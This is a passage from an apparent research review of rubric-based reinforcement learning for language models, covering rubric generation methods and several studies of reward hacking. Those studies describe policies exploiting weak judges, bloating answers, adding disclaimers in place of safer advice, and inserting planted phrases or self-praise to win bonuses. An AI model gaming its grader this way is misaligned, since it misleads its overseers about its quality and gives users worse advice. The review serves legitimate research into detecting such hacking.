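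2. **Merging.** Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write drafts, and a model combines them. Its instructions are to merge two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and to keep the higher weight.
3. **Sharpening.** A model compares two answers that scored very well on the merged rubric. It then adds stricter criteria that the better answer should pass and the other should fail.

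As an example of sharpening, Li and colleagues replace a criterion that only requires code to be correct with one that requires it to handle an edge case in linear time.

A complete rubric from the dataset shows some weaknesses. In the prompt, a user who has had ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it touches the floor. An early criterion gives 10 points for explaining that blood pools in the foot because of gravity, and a later one gives another 10 for the exact phrase "dependent rubor" with a definition. The published rubric doesn't label the stages, but the last five of its 30 criteria look like products of sharpening. They account for 42 of the 228 points and mostly concern wording and layout. One of them gives 8 points for a disclaimer that includes the sentence "I am an AI assistant", as many as the rubric gives for not contradicting the surgeon's instructions.

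The sharpening prompt probably encourages this, because it lists following a format exactly as an example of a good check. In another published rubric, for a multiple-choice question about cards, typesetting the multiplication as a displayed formula earns 10 points, the same as choosing the right option. The cautious merging also leaves duplicates. In the foot rubric, two criteria worth 10 and 9 points both require a list of warning signs.

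### What the training results compare

Li and colleagues trained the 4- and 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3, which had learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They had GPT-5.1 write six answers per prompt, kept the best one if it earned more than 60% of the rubric points, and fine-tuned the models on 30,000 such answers. They then applied reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and no KL penalty.

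| Version of Qwen3-14B | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| Alibaba's own assistant version | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Base, fine-tuned on selected answers | 44.4 | 45.8 |
| Base, reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Base, fine-tuning then reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 58.5 |

ZDNet Korea correctly reported that the HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, but the lower score is the base model's. The gain is 22.6 points over the assistant version that Alibaba released, run without its reasoning mode. The trained 14-billion-parameter model had learned to write answers that meet medical criteria, and it passed GPT-5, which scored 67.2. It hadn't caught up with GPT-5 in general, though. GPT-5 scored 85.7 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

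The HealthBench gain also calls for caution. Li and colleagues report that accuracy, completeness and communication all improved on HealthBench, but the policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained on medical rubrics from the same collection, and its scores on the physicians' consensus criteria fell by half. Both results can be true, because a base model has a lot of room to improve on everything, and HealthBench's overall score can hide a fall on the consensus criteria, which are a small part of it.

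Each of the three stages raised the score. Reinforcement learning with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one pass took the 14-billion-parameter model to 60.9. Adding the principles and sample answers raised this to 63.8, merging to 65.0 and sharpening to 66.2. Sharpening helped more on a second medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, raising the score from 75.6 to 79.5. Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for the prompts of *Rubrics as Rewards* and trained on both versions. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the old rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones, so the quality of machine-written rubrics matters.

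### Larger judges, similar agreement, better training

Li and colleagues compared judges of different sizes with people on 940 criteria, and separately trained the 14-billion-parameter policy against such judges:

| Judge size (parameters) | Kappa with people | HealthBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.58 | 60.3 |
| 30 billion | 0.74 | 62.3 |
| 120 billion | 0.74–0.80 | 66.2 |
| 235 billion | 0.74–0.80 | 66.4 |

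ZDNet Korea wrote that judges with at least 30 billion parameters agree with people more than 90% of the time. The paper instead reports an F1 score of 0.90 for the 30-billion-parameter judge, which is not the same as 90% agreement, and the kappa of 0.74 suggests more modest agreement.

Agreement with people levels off at 30 billion parameters, but the policy trained against the judge of that size ended about 4 points below the policies trained against larger judges. A judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of answers is again a poor guide to how well it will work in training. The people in this comparison also judged only whether answers met the criteria, not whether the criteria were good. A judge can agree with a person perfectly about whether the words "dependent rubor" appear, even if that is a poor criterion.

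### Rubrics that experts write or steer

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue for human-written rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Experts wrote 1,000 training prompts, each with a reference answer and 10 to 40 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each one.

Their authors restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. Someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish doesn't need a beginner's word list, though a literal criterion would reward one. Each author also tests the judge by grading an answer by hand and checking that the judge agrees, then editing the answer so that the correct verdict flips and checking that the judge's verdict flips too. In one such test, the judge flagged "his heart" in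 a poem as a breach of a rule against alliteration, so the author added a definition of alliteration to the criterion.

Training on about 900 of these prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, raised the share of criteria Qwen3-4B met on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. For comparison, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters met 73.9% without this training. A larger model, GLM 4.6, with 355 billion parameters, did train on expert criteria, using customer-support tasks in a simulated company. Its success rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on held-out tasks and from 68.7% to 76.1% on an outside test of customer service.

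The 4-billion-parameter result comes from a single training run, and neither experiment includes a version trained on machine-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues compare one of their gains with a smaller gain from another team's synthetic rubrics, but they call the comparison only suggestive because the models and methods differ. They also cite RubricBench, a study in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones under the same judge. That result concerns grading, so it doesn't show how much a policy would lose by training on the worse rubrics.

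Experts can also write much less. Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment firm Vanguard trained a model to rewrite questions into better search queries (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the question's intent, keeps names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the researchers checked the judge's scores against the experts' grades. The reward combines the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

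Their main argument is that a pass/fail reward often gives GRPO no training signal. If a policy succeeds on a prompt 10% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸) and so receive the same reward. In their run, the mixed reward varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward. Retrieval improved by up to 6.7%. But the experiment used a public set of general questions, so financial expertise was unlikely to affect the results. The baselines were pass/fail rewards, so a rubric written by a model might have done just as well.

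Other developers divide the work differently. In *APTER* (2026), experts maintain a fixed catalogue of criteria, the system uses it to build a rubric for each prompt, and every item can be traced to its source. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, models draft the rubric, experts revise and weight it, and another expert reviews the result.

None of this work gives a price per rubric. Mehta and colleagues say only that expert rubrics cost more, and the $12 that *Autorubric* reports paid for the judge during training, not for writing its expert criteria.

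### How generated rubrics go wrong

A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, using 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric. With rubrics it had written from the prompt alone, its accuracy was 42.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

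Reported defects in generated rubrics include leaving out whole aspects of quality, combining several in one criterion, counting the same thing twice and rewarding the worse answer. Many criteria are also so generic that nearly every answer meets them. Showing the model some sample answers before it wrote the rubric raised accuracy to 66.8%, so much of the problem seems to be that a model writing from the prompt alone doesn't know how answers will differ.

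### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why generic criteria do so much damage in training. In the standard theory, a policy trained on reward *r* with a KL penalty of strength β ends up as

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.2. The trained policy then draws about 40% of its answers from what used to be the top tenth and only about 8% from the bottom half. Mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter, because the policy soon stops writing them. Mistakes among the best answers decide where it goes. And this is where a generic rubric tends to produce ties.

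Their remedy resembles the sharpening stage of the later *RubricHub*. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, scores a pool of answers from stronger models, takes the top two and adds criteria that separate them. It then repeats the process with the new rubric. In a medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring them to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did. Unlike "dependent rubor", this criterion concerns the patient's care.

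They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric and measured how often its medical answers beat those of the finished Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, for strong and weak pairs. Ties count as wrong.

| Rubric | Wins, medical | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
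| One comparison of good answers | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One comparison of very good answers | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four comparisons of very good answers | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| The same, from more varied models | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Even the best rubric separated strong answers correctly less than half the time. Policies still over-optimised in longer runs, but they did so later. Plain fine-tuning on example answers won 25.8% of the medical comparisons, more than reinforcement learning with the prompt-only rubric. To isolate the effect of refinement, GPT-4.1 was used both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics capture GPT-4.1's own preferences. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, but by less, from 0.300 to 0.351.

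### Splitting criteria until they discriminate

Shen and colleagues' method, recursive rubric decomposition, targets generic and redundant criteria. A model writes a rubric after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. One filter then discards any criterion that favours an answer from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over one from GPT-4o, and another discards near-duplicates. The loop stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

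Some criteria still overlap, so the method also adjusts their weights using the covariance matrix Σ of their scores, setting the weights to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones. For example, if two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a third is independent of both, and all three vary equally, the two correlated criteria get weights of about 0.73 each and the third gets 1, so the pair together counts for more than one independent criterion but less than two.

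The whole method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%, with the weighting contributing 3.3 points of the gain. The method depends on good samples, and accuracy dropped to 60.3% when Llama answers replaced Gemini's among the eight. The filter also assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, so it would throw out a valid criterion about a fault that is more common in GPT-4o's answers than in Llama's.

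A Qwen3-4B policy's reward rose by up to 160% during training on 4,000 everyday prompts, compared with 10–20% for older rubric methods. Those percentages don't mean much, because each method apparently measured its progress on its own rubrics, and a stricter rubric starts from a lower score, which inflates the percentage gain. The policy's gains on the hard subset of HealthBench are better evidence. They were 16.0 points on instruction following, 12.5 on completeness and 5.5 on accuracy.

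### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Both methods refine rubrics with honest attempts at the task, but a policy under training will also find answers that nobody would write in good faith. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to look for such answers in advance. One agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a repair agent changes the rubric. The change is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

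In the simplest example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacking answer names Paris but says it is in Asia, so the repair adds a check on the location.

Averaged over nine sets of answer pairs, accuracy at picking the better answer was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with rubrics from the prompt alone, 74.0% with the *Chasing the Tail* method and 72.1% with an equal-weight version of Meta's method. Accuracy was 72.8% when the agents wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so much of the gain comes from having them try to exploit it. In training, the new rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

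One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a defect it can't detect will survive all seven rounds, though an expert might spot it at once. Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't directly test whether a trained policy exploits the rubric less. The rankings of rival methods also warrant some caution, because in Meta's tests recursive decomposition beat *Chasing the Tail* on JudgeBench by 73.3% to 67.6%.

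### Comparisons between experts and models that nobody has run

The fairest comparison so far is still the small experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where training on model-written rubrics gave a HealthBench score 1.1 points higher than training on physician-written ones. Physicians also wrote the test criteria, which should have favoured the physician-written rubrics. But the experiment covered only one 7-billion-parameter policy in one field, and a gap this small could easily disappear in a second run.

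No one has run the same test on the newer generators, though *Rubricon* (2026) came close. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with rubrics from recursive decomposition and once with its own rubrics, and graded both policies with the physicians' criteria. The policy trained on its own rubrics scored higher at every checkpoint. Physicians had already written criteria for all 1,204 prompts, and a third run using those criteria as the reward would have largely shown how generated rubrics compare with expert-written ones, at least in medicine.

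A comparison of expert-written and model-written rubrics would have to keep them equally specific. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written rubrics for a single query picked the better answer more accurately than coarser human-written ones. If experts wrote four criteria for every query and a model wrote 30, the result would reflect the level of detail more than who wrote the rubrics.

Another gap is that nobody has trained the same policy separately on the expert rubrics and the generated rubrics that one budget would buy. Mehta and colleagues used 900 expert rubrics and Li and colleagues used about 110,000 generated ones, but they trained different policies and used different tests. Professionals should grade the final answers without knowing which rubrics were used in training, because a test made of expert criteria favours policies trained on expert criteria, and a model grader favours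 policies trained on rubrics that a similar model wrote.

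## Two experiments on how models game rubric graders

Whoever writes the rubric, a language model applies it to every rollout, and training pushes the policy towards whatever that model accepts. Two studies examined how policies exploit this. At Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against ordinary judges and then identified which points the policies hadn't earned, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University, planted a known bias in the judge and recorded when the policy began to exploit it, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

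### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain they trained it once against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. The weak judge is a realistic choice because it is cheap, and *Rubrics as Rewards* also used it.

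A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the reward, so its score is the gold score here. The team checked all five graders by measuring their agreement with the panel's majority on the untrained policy's answers, comparing each panel member with the other two. They also measured the graders' macro-F1 against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts per domain.

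| Grader | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Macro-F1 with experts, medicine | Macro-F1 with experts, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 95.8% | 0.797 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 96.2% | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 0.809 | 0.813 |

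The panel members agree with each other much more than they agree with the human experts. GPT-OSS-120B matches the experts' grades as well as the panel members do, so when the panel rejects a point that GPT-OSS-120B gave, it isn't clear which is right. The panel is more credible when it disagrees with GPT-4o-mini, but its members match the experts only 3 to 7 points better. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo under different rubrics, so this comparison doesn't cover the kind of text a policy produces late in training.

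### How many of the new points are wrong

A rising reward can come from better answers, from the judge's mistakes, or from both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria the policy had just begun to meet. They saved the policy every 25 training steps and had it answer the same 300 test prompts each time. A criterion is "newly credited" if the training judge marks it met now and did not at the previous checkpoint. The credit counts as wrong if all three panel models reject it. The exploitation rate is

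$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits the ibuprofen policy with warning of bleeding risk (5 points) and suggesting a safer painkiller (3 points). For the second criterion, the policy wrote only that "other options exist", so all three panel models reject that verdict. The rate for that interval is 3 of the 8 newly credited points, or 37.5%.

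With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% at the first checkpoint to 65% at the end of training in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical task against the weak judge, followed almost the same curve, starting near 39% and rising about 25 points. These larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's measure, but they exploited the judge just as much.

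The rate is a share, so it could rise because real improvements become rarer late in training. The panel's own scores are therefore an important second measure. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 24.6 out of 100 to 37.9 at step 250, then slipped to 36.0 by step 450. The policy had stopped improving about halfway through, even though the weak judge's score, which served as the reward, kept rising.

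HealthBench, which the team didn't use in training, followed a similar course:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, but the scores in its table give 19%.) This decline is fairly small, and it mattered less than the 4 points that training against the strong judge would have added.

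Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) found a similar divergence with newer policies. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers. On HealthBench's hard subset, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. They note that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make one fall while the other rises. As a remedy, they drop a random part of each rubric at every step. The replication isn't fully independent, because it also comes from Scale AI and uses the same rubric collection and weak judge.

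*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that a weak judge matters less than this because training is robust to erroneous rewards. However, it uses frontier models as the reference, and it concedes that the reference and training judges may share biases that could matter more as the policy's answers change.

### Three kinds of mistaken credit

The team collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria across the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had been wrong, leaving out the subject matter. The team sorted these sentences into three types of similar size.

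**Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The judge accepts an answer that meets only some of the criterion's demands. For example, a criterion might require an answer to recommend a reduced dose and give the reason for it, but an answer that gives only the dose still gets full credit. In most of these cases, the criterion joins two demands with "and" and the answer meets only one. Less often, the criterion asks for three items and the answer lists two.

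**Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits something the answer never states. For example, a reply might tell a patient to come back in two days, and the judge infers that the patient should watch for warning signs, which the criterion requires the reply to spell out. This type also includes answers that make a recommendation without the reason the criterion requires.

**Loose match (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. For example, one RubricHub criterion requires a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A loose judge could accept a remark that only mentions that blood volume changes during pregnancy.

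The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and both domains. They also hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaknesses are common to rubric grading in general. But one model described all the errors and a smaller one classified them, which could have made the proportions look more alike than they were. Both judges also used the same grading prompt.

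That prompt already included an instruction to return false if any part of a criterion was unmet, so an instruction alone doesn't prevent the most common error. The obvious alternative is to split a compound criterion into separate ones, which is the opposite of ProRubric's grouping.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three frontier-model calls for every test prompt at each checkpoint, which not every developer can afford. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure, the self-internalization gap, that needs only the policy and the rubrics.

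At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers per prompt. Then the same policy computes how probable each answer is in two situations, with the rubric in view and with only the user's question. Writing ℓ for the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\big]$$

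An answer the policy wrote with the rubric in view will usually be less probable without it, so the gap is negative on average. For example, if the log-probability is −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as training teaches the policy to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence from the distribution with the rubric to the one without.

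In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. Both rise early in training regardless, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked, meaning it came closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. A developer who watched the gap in the weak-judge medical run would have stopped training at about step 250, when the panel's score was about 2 points higher than at the end.

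The team ruled out two ways the measure could mislead. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric in view stayed high throughout the weak-judge runs, so a decline in those answers was not closing the gap. The gap also closed more under the strong judge, even though medical answers grew to 2.8 times their starting length there and 4.1 times under the weak judge, so longer answers alone don't explain the result.

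In the same check, the untrained policy scored 75 out of 100 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, the trained policy in the weak-judge run never scored above 38. This is partly because many criteria state the fact they ask for, so showing the rubric reveals the answer. A policy that can't see the rubric has to learn through training to guess what it contains.

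The gap measures how close the policy has come to answers written for the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, while by another measure those answers were getting worse.

### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

For this second measure, the team compared the final policy's answers in the strong-judge medical run with those of the untrained model. The three panel models judged the pairs with and without the rubric. Without it, they saw each pair in both orders, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, and then gave an overall rating.

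The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Ignoring ties, the rubric favored the trained model and the judgment without it favored the untrained model on 304 of 432 prompts. A better training judge can't fix this, because the same three models that chose the trained model's answers with the rubric considered them worse when judging them as a whole.

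The ratings without the rubric, averaged over the three judges, were:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A strong judge still limited the drop in overall rating, which was 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weak judge. These figures seem to come from a slightly different calculation than the table. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

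The paper should have examined its judges' instructions more closely. They tell the judge to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it describes the trained policy's weakness almost exactly, and a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same preference with different judges and a different policy, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole result. But both studies used RubricHub for training, so the size of the effect may be specific to that collection.

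### What the rubrics ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues think the problem lies in what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts as presence or absence items. Presence items give credit for including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a certain format, while absence items give credit for avoiding something, such as errors or invented details. Every weight in this data is positive, so absence items reward an answer that "does not fabricate…" rather than deducting points from one that does, although a penalty item would serve the same purpose.

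| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

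The first five rows are presence items, which carry 90.2% of the weight, and the last two are absence items, which carry 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved the most, but judges without the rubric rated the trained answers slightly less safe. The policy had learned to add a warning, which is easier than giving safer advice.

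The imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric. A physician can list the facts that belong in an answer about fever in a newborn, but there are far more ways for the answer to be misleading or bloated, and nobody can list them all.

As the policy met more presence items, its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see whether the two were linked, the team compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Pooling all prompts would mislead, since hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors. Answers that met more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed no link (−0.01). The policy's individual claims don't seem to have become less accurate, but its longer answers made more claims and so exposed readers to more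 errors.

The damage was much milder on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02 and factual correctness fell by 0.42. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence items carry 22.5% of the weight. That can't explain the ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them. A likelier reason is that the policy wrote less on these prompts, about 3,400 characters on average.

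They acknowledge the other limits. The link between presence items and worse answers is a correlation, and they did not test it by changing a rubric's balance and retraining. They trained each configuration only once, so an unknown part of the difference between runs is due to chance. Apart from the check against experts, every score comes from a model. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has since compared its method with two changes to the balance: adding general criteria for necessity and factual correctness to every rubric, and having a model raise the weights of the absence items.

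### When the rubric rewards a false claim

Besides failing to penalize a bad answer when it is incomplete, a rubric can directly reward one. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks in which the user demands a firm conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so the honest answer is to explain why they don't support it. In one task, the user wants a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contain no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, on the reasoning that no trials means no probability. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

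On the main set of 150 tasks, an attacking model exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. A rubric counts as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as an honest one. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the lowest rate was 36%, but rubrics that stated the honest boundary correctly were never exploited.

Qin and colleagues also tested how much the exploitation rate depends on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. They changed only that model, keeping 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and the judge's scores fixed. The exploitation rate was 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for three configurations. The rates Mahmoud and colleagues report similarly depend on a panel, which they didn't try replacing. The difference between the weak and strong judges is large enough that it would probably remain with a different panel,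 but the exact percentages might change.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, nobody knew in advance which of the judge's habits the policy would exploit. The Tsinghua study, by Wang and colleagues, removes this uncertainty with a test environment called CHERRL (for "controllable hacking environment for rubric-based RL"). One judge scores each rollout against the rubric in the usual way, which gives the clean reward. A second judge looks for one feature, such as a favourite phrase, and returns 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't. The policy trains on

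$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where *b* is the second judge's verdict and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. If one rollout has a clean reward of 0.6 and no favourite phrase, and another has 0.4 with the phrase, the second gets 0.9 and GRPO favours it. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can read off at every step how much of the reward comes from the planted bias.

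They trained Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges, on instruction following (a dataset called VerInstruct) and on HealthBench. Each run had one of four biases:

- **Lexical**: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a "feel free to ask" ending on HealthBench
- **Tone**: warm closing remarks or blessings
- **Self-praise**: a statement that the answer is good or meets the requirements
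- **Format**: a fixed three-part structure

The policy hacked the proxy reward in six of the eight settings. In the other two, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the clean reward and the proxy did not diverge. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced those features in those domains, so it had little chance to discover the bonus.

To date the start of hacking without judging a noisy curve by eye, they required both that the average gap between proxy and clean reward pass a threshold and that the feature appear in a large enough share of the highest-scoring rollouts. With α at 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of rollouts receive the bonus. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common resulting step as the onset. The range from the earliest to the latest onset shows how gradual the change was.

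The table lists the runs in order of onset. The last column compares each policy's final score with that of a policy trained without any bonus. The scores come from HealthBench for the medical runs and from IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the others.

| Data and bias | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 4.2 |
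| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 3.0 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 6.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 11.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 9.6 |

Every policy that hacked its grader learned less than it would have with clean training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and clean training raised that to 47.4. The lexical and tone runs ended at 44.4 and 43.2, keeping a little of the gain. The self-praise run ended at 36.1, well below the untrained model, even though its policy discovered the bonus last, so earlier hacking evidently doesn't mean a worse outcome.

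### Why some shortcuts appear early

The researchers explain the order with the odds ratio in the table. Using rollouts from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they compared how often the feature appeared in successful answers (a clean score above 0.5) and in unsuccessful ones. If 10% of successful answers praise themselves and 17% of unsuccessful ones do, the odds are 0.111 and 0.205, and their ratio is about 0.54. When the ratio is above 1, the feature tends to come with good answers, so the clean reward makes it more common even before the bonus counts for much. The clean reward discourages the feature when the ratio is well below 1.

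The order fits perfectly within each dataset, but there are only three hacked runs per dataset, and the relation looks weaker when the researchers change the size of the bonus. They repeated two settings, VerInstruct format and HealthBench lexical, with α at 0.3 and 1.0. At both values the lexical bias had the lower odds ratio, yet the policy exploited it much earlier than the format bias, at step 133 against 316 and at step 70 against 262. This contradicts their report that biases with lower odds ratios still take longer to discover. Comparing across datasets may not be fair, but these are the only two settings in which they varied α.

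How often the policy produces the feature by chance should also matter, and the odds ratio doesn't measure it. If one rollout in a thousand contains the feature, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of including it, and GRPO can't reward a feature that doesn't appear in the samples. The researchers also use rarity to explain the two unhacked settings.

Their evidence is stronger on what happens after the onset. In five of the six runs, the share of rollouts with the feature rose by at least 40 points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it used the favourite words every time, the warm tone 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95%, but the three-part format only 66%. A larger bonus didn't speed up the spread of the format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring rollouts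 at every value of α. A larger bonus did make the lexical shortcut start earlier on HealthBench, with the onset moving from step 133 to 91 to 70 as α rose.

### Searching the training logs

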